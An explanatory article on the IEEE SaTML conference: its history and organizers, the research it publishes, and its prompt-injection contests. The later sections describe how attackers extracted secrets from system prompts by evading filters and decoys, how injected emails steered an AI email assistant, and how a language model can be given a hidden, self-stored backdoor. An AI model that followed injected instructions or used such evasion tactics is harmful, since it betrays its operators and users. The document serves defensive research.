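# IEEE SaTML, the Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning

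## What is SaTML, and who founded and runs it?

The IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) is an annual three-day research conference. It covers how machine learning systems fail or leak information, especially when someone is trying to make them. (Machine learning means building software by fitting a model to data instead of writing out its rules.) The IEEE, a professional body for engineers, publishes the proceedings, and its Computer Society's committee on security and privacy sponsors the meeting. SaTML first met in Raleigh, North Carolina, in February 2023, and has since met in Toronto, Copenhagen and Munich. On the home page for the coming edition, IEEE SaTML's *5th IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2026), the organizers invite work on attacks and defenses, privacy, fairness, interpretability, the mathematical verification of models,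 and forensic analysis, which means finding out afterwards why a model produced its output. They also invite proposals for contests in which teams attack and defend models.

### The problems it studies

A conventional program follows its code, so an attacker looks for mistakes in the code. A trained model has different weak points because its behavior comes from data that strangers may have supplied, and it has to respond to inputs that strangers may have designed.

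An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a trained model gives the wrong output. At the 2026 conference, François Frankart and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg tested such attacks on models that flag fraud on Ethereum, a public blockchain. A fraudster cannot edit these models' inputs directly, because software computes them from real transactions. The team therefore searched for cheap, valid transactions that would shift the inputs in the fraudster's favor. According to their abstract in IEEE SaTML's *Program*, the attacks succeeded 78.4% of the time against one type of model, with only two or three added transactions. A second type, which uses a sample of an account's neighbors, resisted 85.2% of the attacks.

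In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with training data to change how the trained model behaves. For instance, someone who adds doctored recordings to a speech recognizer's training set may be able to make the trained system mishear a chosen phrase. The first SaTML proceedings (IEEE, 2023) included a paper by Hojjat Aghakhani and colleagues on targeted poisoning of speech recognition.

Poisoning is also a common way to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behavior that appears only when a secret trigger is present. The trigger can be a word, a string of characters or a pattern in an image. Wyllie (2024), in *Secure and Trustworthy ML 2024*, retells a well-known case in which the attacker put a small Hello Kitty logo in the corner of training images and changed their labels to one the attacker chose. The trained model then gave that label to any picture with the logo. Such a model can appear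 to work normally on pictures without the logo, so ordinary accuracy tests are a poor way to find backdoors.

A backdoor can also enter through the compiler, the program that translates a model's code into instructions for the machine. Eleanor Clifford, a doctoral student at Cambridge, presented such an attack, ImpNet, at the 2024 conference. Someone who inspects only the training data and the model's source code won't find the backdoor, because it enters after both. Wyllie overstates slightly in calling the attack completely undetectable. Clifford advised against using a proprietary compiler unless you, or someone you trust, can audit it, which assumes that an audit could find something.

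Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. It is a threat to the people whose records were used. If a clinic trains a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a neighbor's record was in the training set also learns the neighbor's diagnosis. The same technique can also help people with a grievance against the model's maker. At the 2024 conference, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye of Imperial College London gave a tutorial on using it to detect copyrighted documents in the training sets of language models.

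The standard protection is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a computation reveals. In its basic form, take any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record. A randomized computation M satisfies the definition if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee. At ε = 0.1, one person's presence can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10%, so an observer who sees the result can do little better than guess whether that person was in the data. The guarantee requires adding noise, which makes the results less accurate. Each new release about the same people weakens the guarantee, so repeated releases need more noise to maintain it. Monika Henzinger of the Institute of Science and Technology Austria opened the 2026 conference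 with a keynote on differential privacy for datasets that keep changing.

Prompt injection, the newest of these problems, affects language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. The operator, meaning the company or person who deploys the model, usually gives it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's messages. Prompt injection is text that makes the model depart from the operator's or user's instructions. A user may type this text directly. In indirect prompt injection, the text is in material the model reads while it works. For example, an assistant summarizing an inbox may open an email that contains a command to forward the other messages elsewhere, and follow it. The model receives its instructions and the email as one stream of text and has no reliable way to tell which instructions to follow.

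At the 2026 conference, Yizhu Wang and colleagues presented a defense called DataFilter. This separate model reads the user's instruction together with the incoming material and deletes what looks like a command from anyone else before the material reaches the main model. They report that successful attacks fell to nearly zero on several benchmarks. This is weaker evidence about adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense. Anshul Nasery and colleagues showed how much such attacks can matter in another paper at the conference, on "fingerprints" that let the owner of a language model prove ownership. Earlier researchers had mostly tested fingerprints against innocent changes, such as further training. Nasery's team wrote a tailored attack for each weakness they identified, and several of the schemes failed completely.

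### The founding

Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, posted the first call for papers to a mailing list on May 20, 2022. *2023 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2022) lists him and Patrick McDaniel as co-chairs of the program committee. Submissions were due on September 1, and the conference opened on February 8, 2023, less than nine months after the announcement. Its stated aim was to understand the vulnerabilities of machine learning systems, in theory and in practice, and to help develop "a unified, coherent scientific community" around trustworthy systems. The organizers of the 2027 edition still use that phrase.

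McDaniel had supervised Papernot's doctorate at Pennsylvania State University. Papernot then spent a year at Google Brain, at the time one of Google's AI laboratories, according to the biography in *Nicolas Papernot*, published by the Vector Institute, a research institute where Papernot holds a chair. By mid-2023 Papernot was also an associate chair of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy and an area chair of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and so had a post in each of the fields SaTML was meant to bring together. Papernot told Wyllie in 2024 that "we" had begun to build the community at workshops and at existing conferences in both fields, and that it now had "its own home".

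It is harder to establish who that "we" includes. The Vector Institute says Papernot co-founded SaTML, and a speaker's biography in *Keynote Announcement* (2023) says Papernot "co-created" it. The two texts share most of their sentences, so they count as one piece of evidence, and neither names another founder. McDaniel is the obvious candidate for another founder because he co-chaired the first edition. A wider group was also involved, since the first proceedings have separate pages for an organizing committee and a steering committee.

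In 2026 the steering committee had eight members: Papernot, Carmela Troncoso of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, Been Kim of Google, Ben Zhao of the University of Chicago, Bo Li of the University of Illinois, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon, Somesh Jha of the University of Wisconsin, and Timnit Gebru of the Distributed AI Research Institute. McDaniel was not among them. It is unclear whether all eight were founders. Kim has probably been on the committee since the beginning, because the conference still gave Kim's affiliation as Google Brain, which Google merged into DeepMind in April 2023, two months after the Raleigh meeting.

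### Who does what

The program chairs run the selection of papers. McDaniel and Papernot chaired the 2023 program. Papernot stayed for a second year, with Troncoso, then at EPFL in Lausanne, as co-chair. Rachel Cummings of Columbia University and Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin chaired the 2026 program and led a committee of more than 120 reviewers. For 2027, the organizers have invited volunteers, including junior researchers, to nominate themselves for the committee.

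IEEE SaTML's notice for the first edition, *IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, required authors to attach the old reviews if another conference had rejected their paper. If they tried to get around this, for example by changing the title, the chairs could reject the paper without further consideration. The steering committee had a much smaller role under these rules, giving input when the program committee chose the best paper. It also keeps former chairs involved, since Papernot and Troncoso both sit on it after their terms as chairs.

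General chairs manage the event and its venue. In 2026 they were Orestis Papakyriakopoulos of the Technical University of Munich, which hosted the meeting, and Lea Schönherr of the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security. Thorsten Eisenhofer and Stefan Czybik maintained the website as web chairs, and Gautam Kamath of the University of Waterloo handled social media. Cummings, Schönherr and Eisenhofer all had papers in the 2023 proceedings before they became organizers. Schönherr and Eisenhofer co-wrote the paper on the speech-recognition attack.

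Papernot has taken on the same job at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which dates from 1980. He and Michelle Mazurek of the University of Maryland are program chairs for its May 2027 meeting in Montreal.

### Editions, hosts and sponsors

The dates and cities of the first three editions in the table come from *Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML)* in dblp, a computer science bibliography. The list of 2026 keynote speakers comes from IEEE SaTML's home page for that year, *4th IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*.

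| Year | Dates | Place | Program chairs | Keynote speakers | Sponsors and supporters besides the IEEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | February 8–10 | Raleigh | Patrick McDaniel, Nicolas Papernot | — | — |
| 2024 | April 9–11 | Toronto | Nicolas Papernot, Carmela Troncoso | Somesh Jha, Inioluwa Deborah Raji | Schwartz Reisman Institute, Robust Intelligence |
| 2025 | April 9–11 | Copenhagen | — | — | — |
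| 2026 | March 23–25 | Munich | Rachel Cummings, Konrad Rieck | Monika Henzinger, Moritz Hardt, Ashia Wilson, Lorenzo Cavallaro | BIFOLD |
| 2027 | Early May | Reykjavik | — | — | — |

The organizers have not named the 2027 chairs or given an exact date on the home page. The date must be close to May 3, when the *1st Workshop on Incentives and Contribution Evaluation* (WICE) meets alongside the conference in Reykjavik. The workshop covers how to measure and reward what each participant adds when several parties train a model together. Workshops appear to be new to the conference, since the 2026 home page invited proposals only for competitions.

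The first conference met in a Hilton hotel. The third met at the University of Copenhagen, according to IEEE SaTML's *3rd IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, and the fourth at the Technical University of Munich. In Munich, all the talks took place in a single room, and the posters stood in the hall outside. There were 123 posters, compared with 34 papers published by the whole conference two years earlier.

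Support has tended to come from places where the organizers work. Papernot is a faculty affiliate of the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society, which co-sponsored the 2024 conference. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute for machine learning and data management, backed the Munich meeting, and its *SaTML 2026 Conference Contributions* (2026) lists Rieck and both web chairs among the institute's researchers. Companies have also taken part, including Robust Intelligence, an AI security firm that sponsored the Toronto edition and sent a member of its research team, who described the visit in the firm's *Takeaways from SatML 2024* (2024).

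Industry was also represented in Raleigh, where a research team from Arthur, which sells tools for monitoring models, met practitioners from Nvidia and Intuit. The team's *Reflections on SaTML 2023* (2023) describes a meeting that felt practical and was not dominated by the big technology companies. The team had a paper on the program, so they were not detached observers.

The two keynotes in Toronto suggest the range of topics at the conference. Jha spoke on watermarks, hidden marks that identify text or images as AI-generated, and described several ways to remove them. He suspected that companies worry more about forgery, since a person could write something defamatory about himself, add the watermark of a company's model, and sue the company. Raji, a researcher at Berkeley and a Mozilla fellow, spoke about audits of algorithms. She argued that an audit has to end with someone being accountable,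 which an evaluation alone does not achieve. The source for both talks is a warm account by Wyllie, who was a student of Papernot's at the time.

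## What research does SaTML publish, and how does it connect security with machine learning?

Much of the work that IEEE SaTML invites, such as research on fairness or "trustworthy data curation", does not involve an attacker. All of the invited work concerns whether people can rely on a trained model, whatever might make it fail.

IEEE SaTML's *Call For Papers* for the 2025 meeting lists three kinds of paper. A research paper presents new evidence or ideas in up to 12 pages, not counting references and appendices. A systematization of knowledge paper, whose title must begin "SoK:", organizes what researchers know about an area or tests a belief they have long held. A position paper, which can be as short as five pages, makes an argument about the field's direction, open problems or effects on society.

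The 2026 program had examples of the second and third kinds. Robin Staab and colleagues wrote a systematization paper on data minimization, the legal principle that an organization should collect only the data it needs. They found that researchers in neighboring areas had often worked on the problem without saying so. To connect this work, they described the kinds of adversary involved and the points in a data pipeline where one can discard data.

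Ahmed Salem, Andrew Paverd and Sahar Abdelnabi of Microsoft argue in a position paper that a language model, usually assumed to keep nothing once a session ends, can hide information in its own output and recover it when that output comes back as input. They built a backdoor that activates only after a sequence of interactions has met hidden conditions. According to their abstract in IEEE SaTML's program, people can induce this kind of memory today, but whether it could arise on its own is more speculative.

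### From submission to decision

Authors had to submit papers for the March 2026 meeting by September 24, 2025. The timetable has the same stages as the 2025 one, which the organizers explained step by step. Reviewers do not know who wrote a paper, and each paper first gets two reviews. If the program chairs conclude from these that it has no path to acceptance, they reject it without requesting more reviews. In the 2026 cycle, authors learned of these early rejections on October 29, five weeks after the deadline.

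From November 19 to December 3, the remaining authors could exchange anonymous messages with their reviewers and revise their papers. The organizers wanted them mainly to correct factual errors in the reviews and answer specific questions, but allowed new results if they settled an open point. Decisions followed on December 10. Under the 2025 rules, the committee could accept a paper, sometimes on condition that the authors make small changes supervised by a "shepherd". It could also reject the paper or, in a limited number of cases, ask for a major revision, which the same reviewers would then judge.

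The SaTML 2025 organizers encourage authors to use any suitable tool, including language models, for research and writing. Authors must explain a model's role if it is integral to their method, and they are responsible for all text and figures in the paper. The policy, which the organizers adapted from the NeurIPS 2024 call for papers, does not require authors to disclose that they used a model to polish their prose.

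### How the program has changed

The program that McDaniel and Papernot chaired in 2023 had 40 papers in nine sessions. The largest session, with nine papers, dealt mostly with adversarial examples and defenses against them. Privacy and verification had five papers each. Fairness, interpretability, distributed learning and "model governance", which included making models forget data, had four each. Three papers were about attacks during training, and two came under responsible AI. No title mentioned language models, but the papers were due in September 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

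The 2024 meeting was slightly smaller, with 34 papers by Wyllie's count, again in nine sessions, including one on forensic analysis. The number of papers in 2025 can be estimated from the length of the proceedings, which IEEE (2025) lists as 1,026 pages, compared with about 700 in 2023. If papers again averaged nearly 18 pages, as in 2023, there were a little under 60.

SaTML's *Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025), a feed of social media posts, describes some of those papers. It has posts on 23 paper talks from the second afternoon and the third day in Copenhagen, eleven of them about privacy. In other talks, Yigitcan Kaya argued that detecting malware by its behavior is far from a solved problem, and Alexandra Arzberger compared six laser-based object detectors for self-driving cars. None of the 23 posts mentions a language model, though papers about language models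 may have been presented earlier in the meeting.

On the Monday of the 2026 conference in Munich, six of the 21 papers dealt with language models or products built on them, and some applied older ideas to these systems. Chong Xiang and colleagues applied certification, a mathematical guarantee that limits the damage from attacks within stated limits, to models that look up documents before answering. An attacker who plants false passages among the documents may get the model to repeat them. Xiang's team splits the retrieved passages into separate groups, has the model answer from each group, and then combines the answers, so a few bad passages can spoil only a few answers. For some queries they could prove a minimum quality of answer, even against an adaptive attack.

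Most of the other 15 papers that day would have fitted into the 2023 program. They included a more efficient way to verify neural networks, a fairness method for models of networks of people, and a way to combine privately trained models in a single step. Patrick Altmeyer and three colleagues from Delft, who had a 2023 paper on recourse, returned in 2026. Recourse is advice on how to get a different decision, for example after being refused a loan, and their new paper presented a training method meant to make such explanations more realistic. Traditional security subjects also remained. On the Wednesday, according to BIFOLD, Theo Chow and colleagues presented five newly identified factors that make tests of Android malware detectors less reliable.

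The number of papers accepted for 2026 is unclear. According to the program, all accepted submissions would have posters, "numbered #1–#123". That could mean 123 papers, or it could be a range of submission numbers with gaps for rejected papers. If all three days had as many talks as Monday, there would be about 60 talks, so 123 is right only if about half the papers had a poster and no talk. The calls and programs don't give the number of submissions either, so the acceptance rate can't be calculated.

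### Two ways of starting

Security researchers usually begin by asking what an attacker wants, knows about the target and can tamper with, and how much money or effort the attack would take. Machine learning researchers more often begin with a method and a benchmark, a standard test for comparing it with earlier methods. Each approach has a typical failure. A defense that does well on a benchmark can fail when someone studies how it works, and an attack that succeeds in a laboratory can be too much trouble for any criminal to attempt.

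SaTML was meant to join security and machine learning. Papernot's remark to Wyllie about a home for the community is better evidence of that aim than of what the conference achieved. A paper at the first meeting shows more fully how far apart research and practice were.

### "Real attackers don't compute gradients"

A neural network's gradient shows how the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. An attacker who can compute the gradient knows which pixels to alter. An attacker who cannot see inside the model can sometimes estimate the gradient by sending many queries. Thousands of papers use such methods. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued that actual attackers get by with much simpler tactics, and that companies have therefore not prioritized defenses against adversarial examples.

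The idea for the paper came from a July 2022 seminar on machine learning security at Dagstuhl, a German center for computer science meetings. The seminar opened with a survey in which practitioners had answered a question about protecting their models with "Why do so?" According to the conference slides by Apruzzese and colleagues (2023), people from industry kept saying that "real attackers guess". Four of the paper's six authors worked at companies, which gave the team access to systems outsiders rarely see.

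One of these was a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake websites that steal passwords. In July 2022 it analyzed hundreds of thousands of inputs and marked 9,174 as uncertain, for a human to check. Two of the authors went through about 4,600 of these until they had 100 that might be adversarial examples. The tricks were old and took little effort. 23 pages had a blurry logo, 20 had cropped images, and 16 left out the company's name. Others used misspellings such as "Passwrd". The rest of the 4,600 were hard to classify for ordinary reasons, such as a company's new logo.

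This is good evidence that simple tricks still work on a modern detector. It is weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients, because the authors looked only at pages that had left the detector unsure. Their sample would have missed any attack that made the detector confident in the wrong answer. The authors also concede that they can't tell by looking at a change whether it was computed or a lucky guess. On a slide about whether real attackers compute gradients, they write, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

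Facebook's spam defense is a second example of why an attack that works in the laboratory may fail against a deployed system. The defense has four layers. The first looks for automation, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual patterns of activity. Only the last examines the content, with the kind of model that researchers usually attack. Many researchers assume a single model that reads a post and immediately reveals whether the post will be blocked. In Facebook's system, the first layer is likely to stop someone who sends thousands of test posts to estimate a gradient. A blocked spammer typically can't tell which layer was responsible, and the same post may get different responses at different times.

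The third case is about the effort an attack takes, which researchers often measure by the number of queries it needs. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded completely. The winners used 320 queries, the third-place team 608, and the fourth-place team 9,982. But the winners were two people who finished on the last of 42 days, while the third-place team was one person who finished by day 12. The fourth team's queries were automated and probably took little effort. A query count therefore leaves out much of the effort involved, though elapsed time is also a rough measure, since the winners said they had held back to watch their rivals.

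Apruzzese's team then reviewed the research and found that 88 of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021 were about attacks on machine learning or defenses against them. Of these 88, 89% considered only deep learning, meaning neural networks, and 63% tested on images. Only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection, and 20% experimented on real systems. Three papers gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort. Papers also used basic terms differently. The team's poster compares quotations about a "white-box" attacker, one who knows the model's internals, who also has the training data in one paper but not in another.

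All 88 papers came from security conferences, so the divide existed within those venues too. Security researchers who took up machine learning had adopted its image benchmarks, and researchers publishing at a new conference could easily do the same.

The authors made four recommendations:

- Researchers should describe what an attacker wants and knows in relation to the whole system, of which the model is only one component.
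- They should count the cost of attacks and defenses, including people's time.
- Companies should cooperate more, for example by paying outsiders who find flaws and by publishing outlines of how their systems work.
- Researchers should release their code, in a culture that treats mistakes as something to learn from. About half of the 88 papers had done so.

The second recommendation is the most contentious. It implies that a defense has value even if it stops only attackers with limited knowledge, because they are the most common. Many security researchers insist on testing against the strongest attacker, since a defense that depends on secrecy fails when the secret gets out. Both views can be right, depending on the decision. A company choosing what to fix this year should probably start with attacks like the blurry logos, while a researcher who wants to know whether a defense will hold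 for a decade needs the stronger test.

The economic argument also depends on prices that can change. Apruzzese's team quotes Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that the expensive part of such an attack was building a tool that could produce varied attacks without leaving a recognizable mark, not the optimization. If such tools become cheap to build, the case for ignoring these attacks weakens.

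Researchers still use the paper to argue about priorities. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which is about software that watches a network for intruders, cites Apruzzese's team for the point that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients, and treats this as a reason to avoid expensive defenses. Avoiding them is a sensible use of a limited budget, but the lack of recorded cases is weaker evidence if, as Apruzzese's team said, investigators could hardly recognize one.

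### Asking the people who use it

Two papers at the 2026 meeting used interviews to compare research with practice. *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (Kuo, Yadav and Smith, 2025) studied federated learning, a technique for training a model on data that several parties don't want to share. Each party trains the model on its own records and sends the result to a server. The server combines the results and sends back a new version, and the process repeats. In the "cross-silo" form, the parties are organizations such as hospitals or banks.

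Between May and September 2025, the team interviewed 21 people who worked on such projects and compared their concerns with the topics of the 200 most-cited papers. Researchers wrote a great deal about reducing communication between the parties and coping with differences in their data. Few interviewees called communication a major problem. They talked about getting legal approval, explaining the technique to managers, and working with partners who used different names for the same database column. One said that many companies still keep their data in Excel sheets. When interviewees did raise differences in data, they often meant differences in quantity, and complained that a partner with little data would gain more than its share.

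All the interviewees said their projects ran under legal contracts, and every deployment had one trusted coordinator. A contract can't stop a partner from poisoning the model, but it gives the others a way to retaliate. Academics, however, often study dishonest partners. In the same session, for example, Balázs Pejó and colleagues showed how a participant could use poisoning to inflate the score that measures its contribution.

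Kuo and colleagues conclude that research is "largely misaligned with practice". Their interviews support this for existing projects, but the partners in those projects already trusted one another enough to sign an agreement. Protection against a dishonest partner might matter most to hospitals that never reached an agreement, and Kuo and colleagues list work with untrusted parties as an open problem. Only four of the 21 interviewees came from organizations that own the data, while ten worked for platforms that provide the technology. The misalignment also doesn't show that researchers chose the wrong problems, because a machine learning laboratory can help reduce communication costs but can do very little about state privacy law.

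Elnaz Rabieinejad Balagafsheh and colleagues asked 20 Canadian chief information security officers about generative AI, in interviews and a day-long workshop. The officers consistently ranked three dangers highest: data leaking through everyday use of AI assistants, including through logs and backups; prompts that steer an assistant outside the material it is supposed to search; and fake voices that impersonate a boss to demand an urgent payment. Their organizations were best prepared when reviewing a new tool and classifying its data, and weakest once the tool was running. Few teams recorded prompts or assistants' actions in enough detail to detect an attack automatically, so they relied on people to notice.

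This is a change from "Why do so?", and it fits what Apruzzese's team had argued, because none of the three dangers requires a gradient. A person can attempt the second by typing ordinary sentences. With language models, attackers who guess have a more useful target than before. However, the rankings are based on the fears of 20 officers in one country, and a count of actual incidents might produce a different order.

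### One more place to publish

SaTML joined several existing venues for security research. The ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security (AISec) covers many of the same topics in a single day. Its 18th edition took place in October 2025 alongside a large security conference in Taipei, which suggests that the workshop began around 2008. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy is more than 40 years older than SaTML and covers all of computer security. The NDSS Symposium, another general security conference, accepted 265 papers for 2026, at least twice and perhaps four times as many as SaTML.

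A separate venue could split the field further. SaTML's organizers do not consider papers that have been published or are being submitted elsewhere, so a paper at SaTML is one that a larger conference doesn't get. Important work continues to appear at those conferences. The NDSS list includes research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety training. ICML, a large machine learning conference, held a session of talks called *Oral 5A Safety and Security* in July 2025. The security research center CISPA had 16 papers at ICML in 2026. ICML also invites position papers, so they are not unique to SaTML.

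SaTML is too small to cover the whole field. Waseda University (2026) keeps an automatically selected list of preprints on attacks against machine learning and defenses against them, which gained 2,806 entries between mid-September 2025 and the start of September 2026. The selection is broad, but even a tenth of that number would be more than SaTML has published in any year.

The reply to the worry about splitting is that people at a small meeting hear one another, and SaTML's format helps them do so. In Munich, a privacy researcher who stayed in the room on Monday also heard about blockchain fraud, fairness and the concerns of security chiefs, then had a three-hour poster session to ask questions. A specialist at a conference with parallel sessions can avoid all of that. It is harder to say whether this leads to joint work, because nobody seems to have measured it and the most favorable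 accounts come from people with ties to the conference. The clearest example of a SaTML paper that grew out of a conversation between researchers and practitioners is the one by Apruzzese's team, but that conversation began at Dagstuhl, almost seven months before the first SaTML.

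## What did its contests on prompt injection find?

SaTML chooses the contests in its competition track from the proposals it receives. The proposers design and run the contests and present the results at the meeting. SaTML's *Competitions* lists four contests for 2026. The IEEE SaTML program scheduled two of them for a shared 40-minute session on the Monday in Munich.

### A secret in the system prompt

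For the 2024 meeting, researchers at ETH Zurich and their partners ran a capture-the-flag contest, in which teams tried to extract a secret from a chatbot's system prompt. The secret was a random six-character string of letters and digits. Teams could write defenses, attack other teams' defenses, or do both. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules and the outcome.

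A defense had up to three parts, each at most 512 characters long. The first was extra text for the system prompt, such as an order not to reveal the secret. The second was a Python program that could change each reply before the user saw it, and the third was an instruction to a language model that could do the same. Teams wrote defenses for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Meta's open-weight Llama-2 70B.

A chatbot could keep its secret by refusing every request, so the organizers also tested whether the defended models were still useful. They used questions from two standard benchmarks and inspected the defenses by hand. Thirty-nine teams submitted 72 defenses, and the organizers accepted 44.

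In the attack phase, teams could practice on any defense as much as they liked, with random secrets. They then made scored attempts to extract a fixed secret. Success earned up to 1,000 points before bonuses. Each chat after the first reduced that by 50 points, and a team that guessed wrong ten times got nothing. A defense also lost 15% of its value each time another team broke it, so harder defenses were worth more.

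Of the 163 registered teams, 65 attacked, and 35 of those extracted at least one secret. The attackers held 137,063 chats, of which 5,461 (4%) succeeded, and they broke every defense at least once.

The 4% figure understates what a persistent attacker could do. Attacking teams extracted a secret at least once in 610 of the 1,186 pairings of a team with a defense in the data, or 51%.

Success also varied with conversation length. The rates below are calculated from the percentages that Debenedetti and colleagues published, so the counts are approximate.

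| Attacker's messages in the chat | Chats | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112,300 | 3,700 | 3.3% |
| 2 | 12,900 | 630 | 4.9% |
| 3 | 3,500 | 310 | 9.0% |
| 4–7 | 6,100 | 690 | 11.3% |
| More than 7 | 2,400 | 130 | 5.5% |

These rates do not prove that longer conversations cause more successes, because attackers decided when to stop. They could abandon a chat after a flat refusal and carry on with one that was going well. In the scored stage, teams lost points for opening a new chat but not for sending another message, so a careful team had a reason to put a rehearsed attack into one long chat. Teams could also automate their attempts, and a script that sent thousands of single messages would lower the rate in the first row.

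Selection can also lower the success rate of long chats. An attacker who succeeds immediately usually ends the chat, so the longest chats include many in which the attacker had already failed several times. This may be why the rate drops after seven messages.

Some separate evidence suggests that longer conversations help attackers. Two of the three winning attack teams reported that harmless opening questions made the models more cooperative. A proper test would send the same defenses the same request, sometimes in one message and sometimes spread over several.

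### Why the defenses failed

The best defenses came from a team called Hestia, which put false secrets in the system prompt so that an attacker who extracted a secret might have the wrong one. Its Python filter removed recognizable versions of the real secret and capitalized the rest of the reply. A language model then restored normal capitalization. If the secret slipped through, the attacker no longer knew which of its letters were upper case.

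According to SPY Lab, the ETH Zurich group that hosted the contest's website, attackers broke Hestia's two defenses three times in total. Attackers broke every defense in the contest at least once, so they must have broken one of Hestia's only once. Five teams broke the runner-up's defense, and six broke the third-place defense.

The most successful attackers adapted to each defense. They assumed, usually correctly, that other teams had thought of the same protections as they had. Once they recognized the false secrets, they told the model to ignore them. When a filter searched replies for the secret, they asked for it in a form the filter would not recognize. Some filters reacted only to the true secret, so an attacker could confirm a guess by watching for the reaction, without using one of the ten scored guesses.

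Following instructions better did not necessarily make a model safer. Hestia's members noted that six of the seven best defenses ran on Llama-2, although GPT-3.5 followed the defender's instructions more reliably. Once an attacker got past those instructions, GPT-3.5 was also better at following the attacker's directions to disguise the secret. Attackers got past the instructions more easily on Llama-2, but it usually output the secret in nearly its original form, which a filter could catch.

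Attackers broke all 44 defenses, which is strong evidence against relying on short prompts and simple filters. It is weaker evidence about what a company could build, since a company can use more than 512 characters and respond to attacks it notices. But Debenedetti and colleagues point out that the contest was also easier in one way, because defenders knew exactly which string to protect. A company may have to protect something harder to define, such as all its other customers' data.

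### An email assistant that can act

In the 2024 contest the attacker was the user, and the worst outcome was a leaked string. The LLMail-Inject challenge tested indirect prompt injection instead. The attacker could only send an email to someone whose AI assistant might read it later, and tried to make the assistant do something its user had not requested, such as sending an email. It was one of four official competitions at SaTML 2025, according to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025). Rando and Sahar Abdelnabi, who had worked on the 2024 contest, helped organize it.

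An attack had to get through several stages. The assistant had to retrieve the email, the defenses had to miss it, and the model had to carry out the specified action. The four scenarios differed in how many emails the model read at once, where the attacker's email stood among them, whether the assistant would retrieve it by default, and whether the attacker also had to extract data from the inbox. There were five defense settings:

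- Prompt Shields, a classifier that looks for attacks in the text
- TaskTracker, a classifier that looks at the model's internal activity
- A second language model acting as a judge
- Spotlighting, which marks outside material so that the model can tell it from instructions
- All of these together

LLMail-Inject had 40 levels and used two models, Microsoft's Phi-3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The prize pool was $10,000, and the organizers invited the winning teams to present with them at SaTML. Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2024) gave an end date of January 20, 2025, but allowed the organizers to extend the contest if at least a tenth of the levels had each been solved by fewer than four teams. The contest ended in February, so a few levels had probably proved difficult.

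The top two entries, one of them from a single person, each solved 36 of the 40 levels. Eight levels used all the defenses together, so each entry must have beaten the combined defense at least four times.

*LLMail-Inject* (2025), the paper on the whole challenge, reports 839 participants and 208,095 unique prompts. Fewer than 1% of submissions succeeded from end to end. This rate isn't directly comparable with the 4% in 2024, because a submission in 2025 was a single email, while a chat in 2024 could include many messages. The attackers in 2025 also could not read the assistant's replies, though they knew which defenses they faced. The winner, who used the name 0xSombra, objected that a real attacker would first test an attack on their own account.

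An attack success rate below 1% would still matter to a company with millions of users, because an attacker can send more emails for almost nothing. But sending thousands of them gives the defender other ways to notice the attack, as in Facebook's layered spam defense.

### Classifiers and judges

The choice between a text classifier and a language-model judge depends on the cost of running the detector and the harm from its mistakes. A judge costs more to run because a large model has to process everything the assistant reads. A company can raise a detector's recall, the share of attacks it catches, by making it more suspicious, but it will then block more harmless messages.

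*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) later gave some idea of the difference by comparing PromptGuard, a small classifier, with PromptArmor, which asks GPT-4.1 whether a text contains an injection and removes any it finds. One benchmark was AgentDojo, a set of simulated office-type tasks for an AI agent (a model that can use tools). The strongest of its standard attacks succeeded 42.5% of the time without a defense, 35.7% with PromptGuard and 0.4% with PromptArmor.

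The PromptGuard classifier seemed to depend on familiar wording. On another benchmark, it cut the attack success rate from 38.6% to 0.1% when attacks included a stock phrase about ignoring earlier instructions, but only from 34.4% to 33.8% when they did not. Under PromptArmor, the rate was 10.0% with the phrase and 11.2% without it. Both defenses also reduced the agent's ability to complete ordinary tasks. With no attack, the agent completed 81.4% of its AgentDojo tasks undefended, 71.1% under PromptGuard and 72.2% under PromptArmor.

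These products differed from the ones in LLMail-Inject. Wang's team was also promoting a rival defense and had to rebuild PromptArmor from its description because no code was available.

### Changing the defense between rounds

Debenedetti and colleagues had noted that in the 2024 contest, an attacker could keep trying until something got past a filter, while the defender could not keep updating it. LLMail-Inject strengthened its defenses for a second phase, which began on March 13, 2025, reused two of the earlier scenarios and offered $6,000 in prizes. According to Microsoft, the organizers had added a blocklist of attacks that worked in the first phase and paraphrases of them. They had also cleaned up the input, revised the judge's instructions and upgraded both classifiers. They used new wording in the system prompt and the user's request to make the model less likely to follow instructions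 in emails.

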